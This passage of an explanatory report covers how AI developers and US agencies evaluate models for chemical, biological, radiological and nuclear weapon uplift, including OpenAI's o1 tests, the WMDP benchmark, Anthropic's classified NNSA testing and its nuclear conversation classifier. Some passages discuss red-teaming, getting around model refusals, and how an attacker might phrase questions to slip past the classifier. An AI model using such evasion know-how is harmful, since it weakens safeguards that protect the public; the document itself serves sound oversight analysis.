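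Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Because the threshold covers all four kinds of weapon, Anthropic would need grounds to rule out each one, even though the evidence that prompted its concern was about only one.

### Costs and benefits of sharing

A shared threshold can hide which kind of weapon led to a rating. If a company announces only that its model is "high" for CBRN, a hospital, a chemical supplier and a nuclear regulator can't tell which of them should worry. The rating can also stay the same when a new risk appears. Suppose a model reaches OpenAI's high level because it can help with biological weapons, and its successor can help just as much with chemical weapons too. The published rating would still be high, although the company's own testers may notice the change.

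Safeguards can be poorly matched to the risk for the same reason. If a model crossed the threshold by helping people obtain radioactive sources, a classifier for biological questions would inconvenience virologists without making the sources any harder to obtain.

A single threshold, however, is much simpler to write and explain. A company that wanted four would have to define a dangerous level of nuclear help, and it may not have the knowledge or security clearances to do this well. A broad phrase also makes it less likely that a threat will fall between two categories. If separate teams handled chemical and biological weapons, for example, each might assume that the other was testing for ricin. Sabotage at a nuclear power station could similarly fall between the radiological and nuclear categories. But because most overlaps are within these two pairs, they are a better argument for joining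 chemical with biological and radiological with nuclear than for joining all four.

Caution is a weaker argument for a single threshold than it first appears. Four separate thresholds would be just as sensitive, because a positive result for any weapon would still lead to a response. A shared threshold is more cautious only if the response also covers the other three weapons. With Opus 4, the protection against theft covered them automatically, but the new classifiers at first did not.

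Requiring evidence about all four kinds of weapon is also cautious, provided the company collects it. If a company tests biology thoroughly, looks briefly at the rest and then declares its model below a "CBRN" threshold, it has claimed more than it knows. A narrower threshold, like those OpenAI adopted in 2025 and Anthropic later wrote for chemical and biological weapons, could let the company limit its claim to what it had tested.

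## What is tested under each letter

A company that declares its model below a CBRN threshold needs evidence about four kinds of weapon, but most of the tests published in developers' system cards concern biology. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) is unusual because it has a separate section on radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers o1, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

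### OpenAI's nuclear and radiological tests

For its most realistic test, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with industry or government experience to ask o1 for help with steps in making a nuclear or radiological weapon. They used a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and they rated each conversation on OpenAI's four-level risk scale. Four of the 42 conversations were first rated high, but OpenAI had other experts review those four, and they lowered all of them. The final ratings were 32 low and 10 medium.

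Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, also wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions for OpenAI. The larger set has 222 nuclear engineering questions on topics such as enrichment, reactor physics, dirty bombs and the theft of radioactive material. The released version of o1 did 20 percent better on these than GPT-4o, an earlier model. The smaller set has 87 harder questions that require practical knowledge, extra calculations or connections between fields, and o1 scored 70 percent on them. OpenAI doesn't say how human experts would have done, although it had experts answer several of its biology question sets.

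The harder set covers a sensible range of subjects. Of the ten topics OpenAI lists, three are about acquiring radioactive sources, two about sabotage and one about evading detectors. When nuclear specialists spoke to the Frontier Model Forum the following year, they similarly stressed theft and sabotage over weapon design.

OpenAI rated o1 "low" for nuclear and radiological weapons. The rating applies to the released version, which refused all the requests that had led to medium or high ratings. Without those refusals, about a quarter of the conversations reached medium, so the low rating reflects the refusals as well as the model's capabilities. OpenAI said it had used no classified information and so could not assess some steps in making a weapon. It said a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

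There was also some doubt about which model OpenAI had tested. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the card mostly describes versions other than the released one. He also finds many of o1's scores on the dangerous-capability tests too low to be a believable measure of its ability. This criticism isn't specific to the nuclear section, but if it holds there, the 70 percent may be an underestimate.

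### What later system cards kept

In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave o3-mini a single "medium" grade for CBRN. OpenAI had previously rated o1 medium for chemical and biological weapons and low for radiological and nuclear weapons, so the combined grade alone was less informative than o1's separate grades.

That April, OpenAI stopped treating nuclear and radiological weapons as a category to measure with every major release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to keep checking that models refuse dangerous questions about such weapons, but those checks don't measure whether a model is able to answer. That ability matters if someone finds a way around the refusals or steals the model's files.

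OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists capability tests for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but neither of Hecla's question sets. OpenAI may still use Hecla's sets privately, because under the framework, OpenAI promises to publish findings on nuclear and radiological risks only "where feasible".

Anthropic kept the CBRN heading for longer, but the tests it published under it were biological too. For Claude Opus 4, the CBRN part of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) includes tests of whether the model helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. A few months later, the "CBRN evaluations" section of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* summarized results only for biological risk. In February 2026 Anthropic still gave its conclusions on Claude Opus 4.6 under the CBRN name, but by May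 its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the same part of its work as covering chemical and biological weapons. US government specialists have tested some of Anthropic's models on nuclear questions, but the detailed results are secret.

Meta tests only for chemical and biological threats, in line with its policy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta model for programming, includes scores on public question sets for both.

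The table lists these results alongside those of the Amazon trial, which tested people on all four kinds of weapon. Each cell gives the kind of test, then the result.

| Model or study | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 (December 2024) | Expert exercise shared with biology; medium | Question sets, expert comparisons, software tasks; medium | Question sets, expert conversations; low | Question sets, expert conversations; low |
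| Amazon trial (2026) | Trial with people; no material uplift | Trial with people; no material uplift | Trial with people; material uplift | Trial with people; no material uplift |
| Meta, Code World Model (2026) | 408 questions; 64.6% correct | 1,273 questions; 78.1% correct | Outside Meta's policy | Outside Meta's policy |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Joint rating with biology; CB-1 | Joint rating with chemistry; CB-1 | None in results summary | None in results summary |
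| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Biology tests as indicator; high | Question sets, prediction tasks, red-teaming, outside evaluator; high | None listed | None listed |

Anthropic labels a model CB-1 if it can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can help them make new ones. It judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Claude Fable 5* records a closer decision in June 2026, when Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Neither rating shows whether chemistry or biology was decisive.

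The tests behind these joint ratings seem to lean towards biology. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, reports that the newest automated CB-2 test its writers knew of involves designing RNA sequences.

### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark

Most developers keep their test questions private, so outsiders can't use them to compare models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a public alternative, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The first version had 4,157 questions with four possible answers each and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The revised version, which Meta used, has 3,668 questions.

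More than half of the questions in this test named after weapons of mass destruction are about computer attacks. The 1948 United Nations definition of those weapons doesn't include such attacks. The first version had 2,225 questions on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. The chemistry questions also cover explosives. Neither version has any questions on nuclear or radiological weapons.

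Li and colleagues cite the American government's concern about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, but they don't explain in their account of the design why they left out radiological and nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that the people who wrote the questions worked in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Another is that the team had lawyers check the questions against American export controls, and public questions about nuclear weapons would probably have been harder to clear.

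"Proxy" means that the team asked about knowledge related to the most hazardous details, such as earlier research that a weapon-maker would build on, because publishing questions about the details themselves could help an attacker. The team checked this approach with 122 biology questions that it had removed as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, which is decent evidence that the public ones are a fair substitute. The team describes no similar check for chemistry.

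Meta's report uses the benchmark to compare its Code World Model with other models. Code World Model answered 78.1 percent of the biology questions and 64.6 percent of the chemistry questions correctly. Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, scored 86.4 and 76.5 percent, and two other companies' models also scored higher on both subjects. Meta can reasonably conclude that the new model adds little to the knowledge already available from similar models. But all of these models scored far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the comparison doesn't show that any of them is safe.

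### What a high score shows when material is scarce

Li and colleagues warn that a high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because a model that scores well may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon.

The same caution applies to o1's 70 percent on the harder nuclear and radiological questions. The score shows that the model knew a good deal of specialist material, and earlier scores show that this knowledge was growing. Because the questions were unclassified, the score doesn't show whether the model could supply secret design details. It also doesn't show whether a person could act on the answers. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* makes a similar complaint about the biology tests on o1-preview, an earlier version. OpenAI had found that the model helped trained experts plan, but a novice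 would also need coaching through practical laboratory work.

A simple invented calculation shows why scarce material changes the meaning of a score. Suppose an attacker needs both knowledge and material, and the two are independent:

chance of success = chance of having the knowledge × chance of getting the material.

Suppose that, for a biological weapon, the chance of having the knowledge is 5 percent and the chance of meeting the other requirements is 50 percent. The combined chance is 2.5 percent, and a model that supplied all the knowledge would raise it to 50 percent. For a nuclear weapon, suppose the chance of having the knowledge is 50 percent and the chance of getting fissile material is 0.1 percent. The combined chance is 0.05 percent, and the same model would raise it only to 0.1 percent. Two equally high test scores would then correspond to an increase of 47.5 percentage points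 for the biological weapon and 0.05 for the nuclear weapon.

Doubling a tiny chance can still matter when a city could be destroyed. The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that knowledge doesn't help anyone get the material.

Li and colleagues had to answer the same objection for biology, since a would-be attacker also needs equipment and ingredients. They give three reasons for testing knowledge anyway:

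- equipment and ingredients may become easier to get as laboratories automate and sell their services;
- some knowledge helps directly with getting them, such as knowledge of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders;
- knowing about a more dangerous weapon raises the expected damage even if other obstacles remain.

The point about automation doesn't apply well to nuclear weapons, because no commercial laboratory will enrich uranium for a stranger. The point about expected damage is also weaker there, since even a crude nuclear bomb would be catastrophic. But knowledge that helps someone get material matters a lot for radiological weapons. The investigators who got a licence for a fake company in 2007 did so because they knew how to apply for one.

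For these weapons, the most useful questions are therefore about obtaining, moving and protecting material. OpenAI's harder set included such questions, but the system card gives only one score for all 87 questions. A model could have reached 70 percent by doing very well on enrichment and badly on obtaining radioactive sources, or the reverse, which would be more worrying for a dirty bomb.

### Biology as the indicator for chemistry

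OpenAI kept chemical weapons in its main categories in 2025 but put less emphasis on testing for them separately. Its framework says in a footnote that OpenAI will build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. It prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe.

The Astra card applies this rule. OpenAI ran four tests to see whether the model could help a novice with a known threat, and all four are about laboratory biology:

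- 322 questions on virology experiments that have gone wrong, some with images;
- 108 questions on fixing errors in published laboratory procedures;
- 60 questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print;
- 156 questions on procedures that scientists had used themselves and not published.

Astra passed OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests. On the virology questions, it scored about 56 percent against a level of 31 percent, which OpenAI based on how strong human experts performed. On the practical knowledge questions, it passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating what a model knows. OpenAI then treated Astra as "high" for biology and chemistry together. OpenAI also cites red-teaming and outside testing as evidence, some of which may have involved chemistry, but SecureBio, the outside evaluator it describes in this part of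 the card, tested biology.

The o1 card included at least one exercise with chemists. Experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried 34 scenarios to see whether the model could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 scenarios medium risk and 12 low, but OpenAI didn't separate the chemical scenarios from the biological ones in these totals.

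Whether biology is a good indicator depends on how closely a model's abilities in biology and chemistry move together. Meta's comparison offers a little support, because its four models rank in the same order on both sets of questions. But four models is a very small sample, and the differences between some of them are within the margin of error.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests the opposite. They tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from existing models while leaving their other abilities intact. One model, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent on the biology questions, close to guessing, but only from 54.4 to 50.2 percent on the chemistry questions. Someone who tested the altered model only on biology would have thought it nearly harmless, even though it kept almost all of its chemistry knowledge.

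The researchers created that gap deliberately, so it isn't typical of ordinary models. But a company that considers biology the greater danger has a reason to do something similar, for instance by leaving virology papers out of a model's training data. If that safeguard worked, the model's results on biology tests would be a worse guide to its abilities in chemistry.

For Astra, the shortcut probably made little difference at the "high" level, since the biological results were enough to require safeguards for the whole category. It could matter more at "critical", the level for help with highly dangerous new weapons. In OpenAI's four current tests for that level, a model must predict how well altered viruses package their genes, how mutations change a human protein, which cells certain coronaviruses can enter, and how bacterial viruses evolve. Astra scored below the warning level on all four.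 A model could become much better at designing toxic chemicals without improving on any of these tests. In 2022, a drug-discovery program proposed nerve agents without using virology.

### Chemical and explosive threats

In their TIME opinion essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist releasing a pandemic virus and neglect states and organised groups. Hersman formerly directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The two writers say that pandemic tests cannot replace tests on chemical weapons, improvised explosives or biological agents that don't spread between people, because the technical steps are different. Making and using sarin has little in common with growing a virus.

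Hersman and Nelson's complaint about publication fits the Astra card well, since none of its listed tests is specific to chemistry or explosives. It fits Meta less well, although 408 multiple-choice questions are a weak substitute for a trial with people. Hersman and Nelson show that the public evidence is lopsided, but it is harder to establish that nobody is doing the work, since a company may test for these threats without publishing the results.

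The National Academies reported that terrorists have done more harm with chemicals than with biological or radiological weapons, which supports giving chemistry more attention. Developers, however, mostly choose their tests by how bad the worst case could be, and a pandemic would be by far the worst. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Oklahoma City bomb, which killed 168 people, would not meet this definition, so most explosives fall outside the framework however much a model could help with them. OpenAI separately checks that Astra handles requests for help with violent attacks safely, but this doesn't measure how much the model could contribute to an attack.

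Hersman and Nelson reply that smaller attacks could still kill many people, and that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". They give no example of this progression. Aum Shinrikyo went the other way, turning to sarin after its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. That history is a better argument for separate chemical tests, because a group that fails with biological weapons may try chemical ones next.

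## National laboratories and testing with classified knowledge

OpenAI said in 2024 that comprehensively testing its o1 model for nuclear risks would require the Department of Energy's involvement. A company can test a model's knowledge of biology by hiring virologists to write questions. It can't easily do the same for nuclear weapons, because American law restricts the information a realistic test would need, even if the company's own staff worked it out.

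### Secrecy that doesn't depend on the source

Most American government secrets exist because an official decided to classify information that the government owned or controlled. Congress set a different rule for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the act in 1954. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material, or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies before any official has seen it, no matter who produced it.

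In 1964, what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began an experiment in which it asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently found credible. The government later released a summary of the project with large parts blacked out, even though the physicists had started from public material.

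The government has also applied the rule to people outside its own laboratories. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, whose author said he had pieced the article together without access to secrets. Officials dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

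The rule makes it hard for an AI developer to write a test and to mark it. A test question needs a known answer, and for the most sensitive steps in making a bomb, the people who know the answer hold security clearances. If one of them told the company that its model had answered correctly, that would confirm the secret. A company that assembled a large set of questions with accurate answers might be keeping Restricted Data on computers that the government hasn't approved for it. A court might not punish the company, since the criminal penalties for disclosure depend on what the person intended or had reason to believe, but few companies would want to take the risk.

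This legal problem is almost entirely limited to the nuclear part of CBRN. Biology and chemistry have no equivalent rule. Governments classify some of their own work on pathogens and nerve agents, but a private scientist can generally write down what she has worked out herself. Much of the information relevant to a dirty bomb also falls outside the rule, because such a bomb needs no fissile material.

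### Claude in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic took this problem to the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Anthropic's published accounts disagree about when the work began. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024, but in an August 2025 post about its nuclear classifier, it gives the date as April. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had begun working with the NNSA and the national laboratories in April 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. Most likely, the parties made a formal agreement in February and started testing in April. This is consistent with the NNSA's testing Claude 3 Sonnet first, since Anthropic released that model in March.

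The government needed its own copy of the model because the testers' questions could be as sensitive as the answers. A weapons designer who asks a chatbot about a particular difficulty reveals that the difficulty matters. Normally a user's questions go to the company's servers, where its staff may be able to read them. In a Top Secret environment, the questions and answers stay on computers that only people with clearances can use. Axios made the tests public in November 2024 in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which reported that Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment.

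NNSA staff then red-teamed the model, looking for ways someone could use it to develop a weapon. They went on to test a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that was due to run until February 2025. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism, told Axios that the concern was output that might "represent nuclear or radiological risks". The work therefore covered both the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN.

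To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance" from its tests, according to the Opus 4 system card. The company might learn that a new model is more worrying than the last one, but not which answers caused the concern. The public learns even less, because Anthropic says in the system card that it does not publish the results. It did tell Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

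These unpublished tests mattered a good deal. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself. It also ran no specific chemical evaluations, relying instead on analysis by the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Of the four kinds of weapon in its CBRN threshold, Anthropic's own testing programme covered only biological weapons.

This mattered little for Claude Opus 4, because the biological results were enough to bring in stronger safeguards, but it mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released the same day without them. Anthropic's published justification is that Sonnet 4 stayed below the level of concern for "bioweapons-related capabilities". But for nuclear weapons, which the threshold also covered, readers have to trust an evaluation that even Anthropic saw only in summary.

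### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The classifiers it had released with Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, so the new one extended automated monitoring to a second type of CBRN weapon.

The NNSA drew on what its staff had learned in a year of red-teaming in the Top Secret environment to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they turned it into a classifier. The agency could therefore share some of what it knew about dangerous conversations without revealing the secrets behind it.

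Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier. Anthropic had promised its users privacy, so they did not use real conversations with Claude, and the NNSA could not share classified examples. They instead used invented prompts, some harmful and some harmless, which Anthropic generated from examples that the NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

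In what Anthropic calls preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. It mislabelled the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts as harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first misreported that 5.2 percent as harmless conversations labelled harmful.

Anthropic doesn't give the mix of prompts, but these figures are enough to estimate it. Because all the mistakes were missed harmful prompts, the overall error rate is the miss rate multiplied by the harmful share of the test:

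0.038 = 0.052 × harmful share, so the harmful share ≈ 0.73.

Roughly three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful, so if there were about 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have nearly a 1 in 10 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The test is decent evidence that false alarms are uncommon, but not that they are rare enough for a service with millions of users.

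The difference matters because very few people who talk to Claude about nuclear subjects are trying to build a bomb. Suppose 100 out of a million such conversations are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of those 100. The usefulness of its warnings would then depend almost entirely on how often it flags harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Dangerous conversations caught | Share of warnings that are right |
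|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 95 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 95 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 95 | about 49% |

The test result of zero false alarms is compatible with all three rows.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment, it did raise false alarms. While nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, had enough context to identify these as harmless. Anthropic's post reports the false alarms openly, but they don't fit well with its claim that the test suggests the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions".

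Anthropic also reports that, on real traffic, the classifier caught some deliberately dangerous questions from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the invented prompts because nobody wrote the questions to fit the classifier. But the red-teamers were trying to sound dangerous to Claude, while a careful attacker would probably try to sound like a student. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate without knowing how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

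Axios reports that Anthropic used the prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, whereas Anthropic describes them only as a way to validate and refine it. Either way, if the final figures come from prompts that had already guided changes to the classifier, they probably overstate its performance somewhat. New prompts in each round would have avoided this, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it wrote any.

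### Doubts about tests that nobody outside can see

A reassuring result from a secret test could mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help, that it has the knowledge but refused to share it, or that the testers asked the wrong questions. When a test is published, outsiders can try to tell these explanations apart by looking at the questions and the version of the model, as they did with OpenAI's o1, but they can't do that with the NNSA's tests.

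A commercial chatbot may have no secrets to reveal, because companies train models mostly on public text, which shouldn't include classified designs. If a model's training data contained no secrets, testers with clearances might spend a year confirming that it can't reveal any.

A model may not need to have seen classified information to produce it. The Livermore physicists got a long way using public sources, and a model could similarly combine published facts into something the government restricts. An ordinary tester might not recognise a correct answer among several plausible wrong ones, but a weapons designer would. This is a strong reason to involve the laboratories in testing at least once for each large advance in ability. The answers would still be of little use to a group without fissile material.

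The classifier relies on indicators of "nuclear weapons development", so it may also miss conversations about theft and sabotage, which most worried the Frontier Model Forum's nuclear specialists. Someone planning a theft might ask about court records, delivery schedules or how to win an employee's trust. The list of indicators could include some of these signs, but only the NNSA and Anthropic know what is on it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention radiological weapons, even though the partnership's tests cover them.

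Another concern is that the government both tests the models and buys them. When Axios reported on the tests in 2024, it noted that AI companies were racing to win federal contracts, and Anthropic had just arranged to supply Claude to American intelligence agencies. This overlap gives a laboratory that wants to use a model some interest in finding it safe, and a company that wants to sell to the laboratory some interest in appearing cooperative. Nothing suggests that these interests affected the results, but the secrecy of the tests makes that hard to rule out.

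Some of the secrecy seems avoidable. The NNSA could not publish its questions, but it could probably publish a grade. OpenAI's experts rated o1 "low" for nuclear and radiological weapons without revealing anything that would help a bomb-maker, and a similar grade from people with access to classified information would be more useful. Would-be attackers would learn from a "high" grade which model to use, but the agency could delay publication until the company had added safeguards, as software companies do with security flaws.

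### Who tests for which weapons

When the Anthropic work began, the Department of Energy already had a testing task under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In a national security memorandum a year later, Biden called for AI safety tests in classified settings. He asked the department, mainly through the NNSA, to develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. This included automated tests, facilities that could use Restricted Data, and a secure way to bring companies' models into them.

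The memorandum also assigned the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to lead voluntary unclassified tests of new models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It explicitly excluded nuclear risk from these tests and gave it to the Department of Energy. So the government grouped the dangers as CBRN but assigned the tests according to who could handle the information. The memorandum also asked for a plan for classified tests on chemical and biological threats, with the Department of Energy again taking part.

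A month later the institute set up Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group to coordinate these agencies. Its founding members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members were to develop tests and carry out red-teaming together. NIST lists "radiological and nuclear security" as one area and "chemical and biological security" as another, alongside cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Pairing the CBRN categories this way is sensible because nuclear and medical knowledge mostly belong to different members.

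Membership of the group doesn't imply work on nuclear weapons. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State was one of the ten laboratories. When it joined, it announced that its two representatives were an applied research psychologist and the leader of its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Both spoke about evaluating AI in general, and neither mentioned any particular weapon. At that point, the laboratory seems to have contributed people who knew how to study AI systems.

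TRAINS continued after the change of president. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and directed it to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. According to NIST, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

CAISI's access to models grew as well. The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions makes it easier to tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge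 or merely refuses to share it. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports.

All five companies therefore had a formal arrangement for government testing by the spring of 2026, but CAISI's published priorities cover only two of the four CBRN categories. Testing AI models for nuclear risks still depends on the Department of Energy.

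### The laboratories' scientists and computers

AI companies work with the weapons laboratories on more than nuclear weapons. OpenAI's first announced project with Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, was about biology.

In July 2024 OpenAI and the laboratory said they would study whether GPT-4o could help people do ordinary biology lab work, such as growing and separating cells. They planned to include experts and novices, who could show the model what they were doing and ask what had gone wrong. These harmless tasks stood in for the practical skills that a biological attacker would need and that OpenAI's question sets can't measure well.

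Los Alamos was a reasonable place for such a study because the Department of Energy and its predecessors have funded biology for decades, at first to learn how radiation affects living things. GenBank, the public database of genetic sequences, began there. Los Alamos had biologists, working laboratories and experience with security, and OpenAI probably could not have found many other institutions with all three.

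The later work was mainly about research. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The planned uses included energy, basic science, cybersecurity and nuclear security. For nuclear security, OpenAI said researchers with clearances would review proposed uses and advise on safety. The laboratory was using the model for its own work, so the arrangement resembles a supply contract more than a test.

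Anthropic's relationship with the department widened in a similar way. In February 2025, scientists from several national laboratories tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real problems from their own fields at the department's 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. Anthropic said that this took the partnership "beyond security testing". It later offered the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers who could connect it to scientific instruments. Anthropic said Claude could, for example, speed up permits for energy projects and provide early warning of biological threats.

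The CBRN label explains some of these arrangements better than others. It probably helped put nuclear weapons on Anthropic's list of risks, and secrecy law then left the company with few possible partners besides the NNSA. The Top Secret copy of Claude and the list of nuclear indicators would be hard to explain if the category didn't include nuclear weapons. But the label doesn't explain Venado or the AI Jam, which make sense for any AI company that wants scientific customers and any laboratory that wants better tools. The biology project at Los Alamos reflects both the label and these ordinary interests. OpenAI was studying a CBRN risk there, but it needed the laboratory's biologists rather than nuclear secrets.

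The label may have mattered most at the beginning. Testing gave the NNSA a reason to bring a commercial model into a classified environment when such models were new there, and that experience presumably made other uses easier to approve. The only evidence for this is that Anthropic's nuclear tests came before most of the scientific work. OpenAI began working with the same laboratories without any announced nuclear tests of that kind.

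### The federal break with Anthropic in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". According to Fortune (2026), he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The dispute was over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over testing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that act without human control, while the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a "supply chain risk" and forbade military contractors to do business with it.

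The order directly affected the national laboratories. On the day it was issued, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley. Hegseth's ban complicated matters further because some of the private contractors and universities that run most of the national laboratories also work for the military. A few days later, Buntz's *Can your lab still use Claude?* (2026) described federally funded laboratories as unsure whether they could keep using the model without risking their government work.

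The NNSA's position was vague. A spokesperson told the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor in March that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement neither ended the nuclear testing nor exempted it, and the agency doesn't appear to have announced the result of its review.

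Read literally, Trump's order covers the tests, because NNSA staff have to run Claude to test it. There is a good argument for an exception, since an agency that examines a product for dangers isn't relying on it, and the public can keep using Claude whether or not the government does. Officials made at least one exception elsewhere. In May the White House chief of staff approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency with no connection to the NNSA, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Officials made this exception because the intelligence agencies were short of the newest chips and Anthropic's model could run on older ones.

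The courts have not settled whether the Pentagon may label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Neither ruling decides whether the Department of Energy may test Claude for nuclear risks.

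The classifier is less exposed to the dispute than the tests are. Anthropic runs it on its own systems and already has the NNSA's list, so the company can keep monitoring conversations without the government's help. Updating the list would be harder, because a newer model might help with steps that testers in 2024 didn't think worth flagging, and Anthropic can't find out on its own which of those steps involve secrets.

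## Developers that split the category and laws that keep it whole

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons among its main risks, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. The same secrecy had led Anthropic to turn to the NNSA. Ten months after OpenAI's decision, Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds. Meanwhile, lawmakers and officials in California, New York and the European Union were writing all four types of CBRN weapon into rules for AI developers.

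### OpenAI's five criteria

The revised Preparedness Framework sorts risks into two groups. OpenAI measures "Tracked Categories" with every covered release and prepares safeguards for them. "Research Categories" could also lead to severe harm, but OpenAI is still working out how to assess them. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

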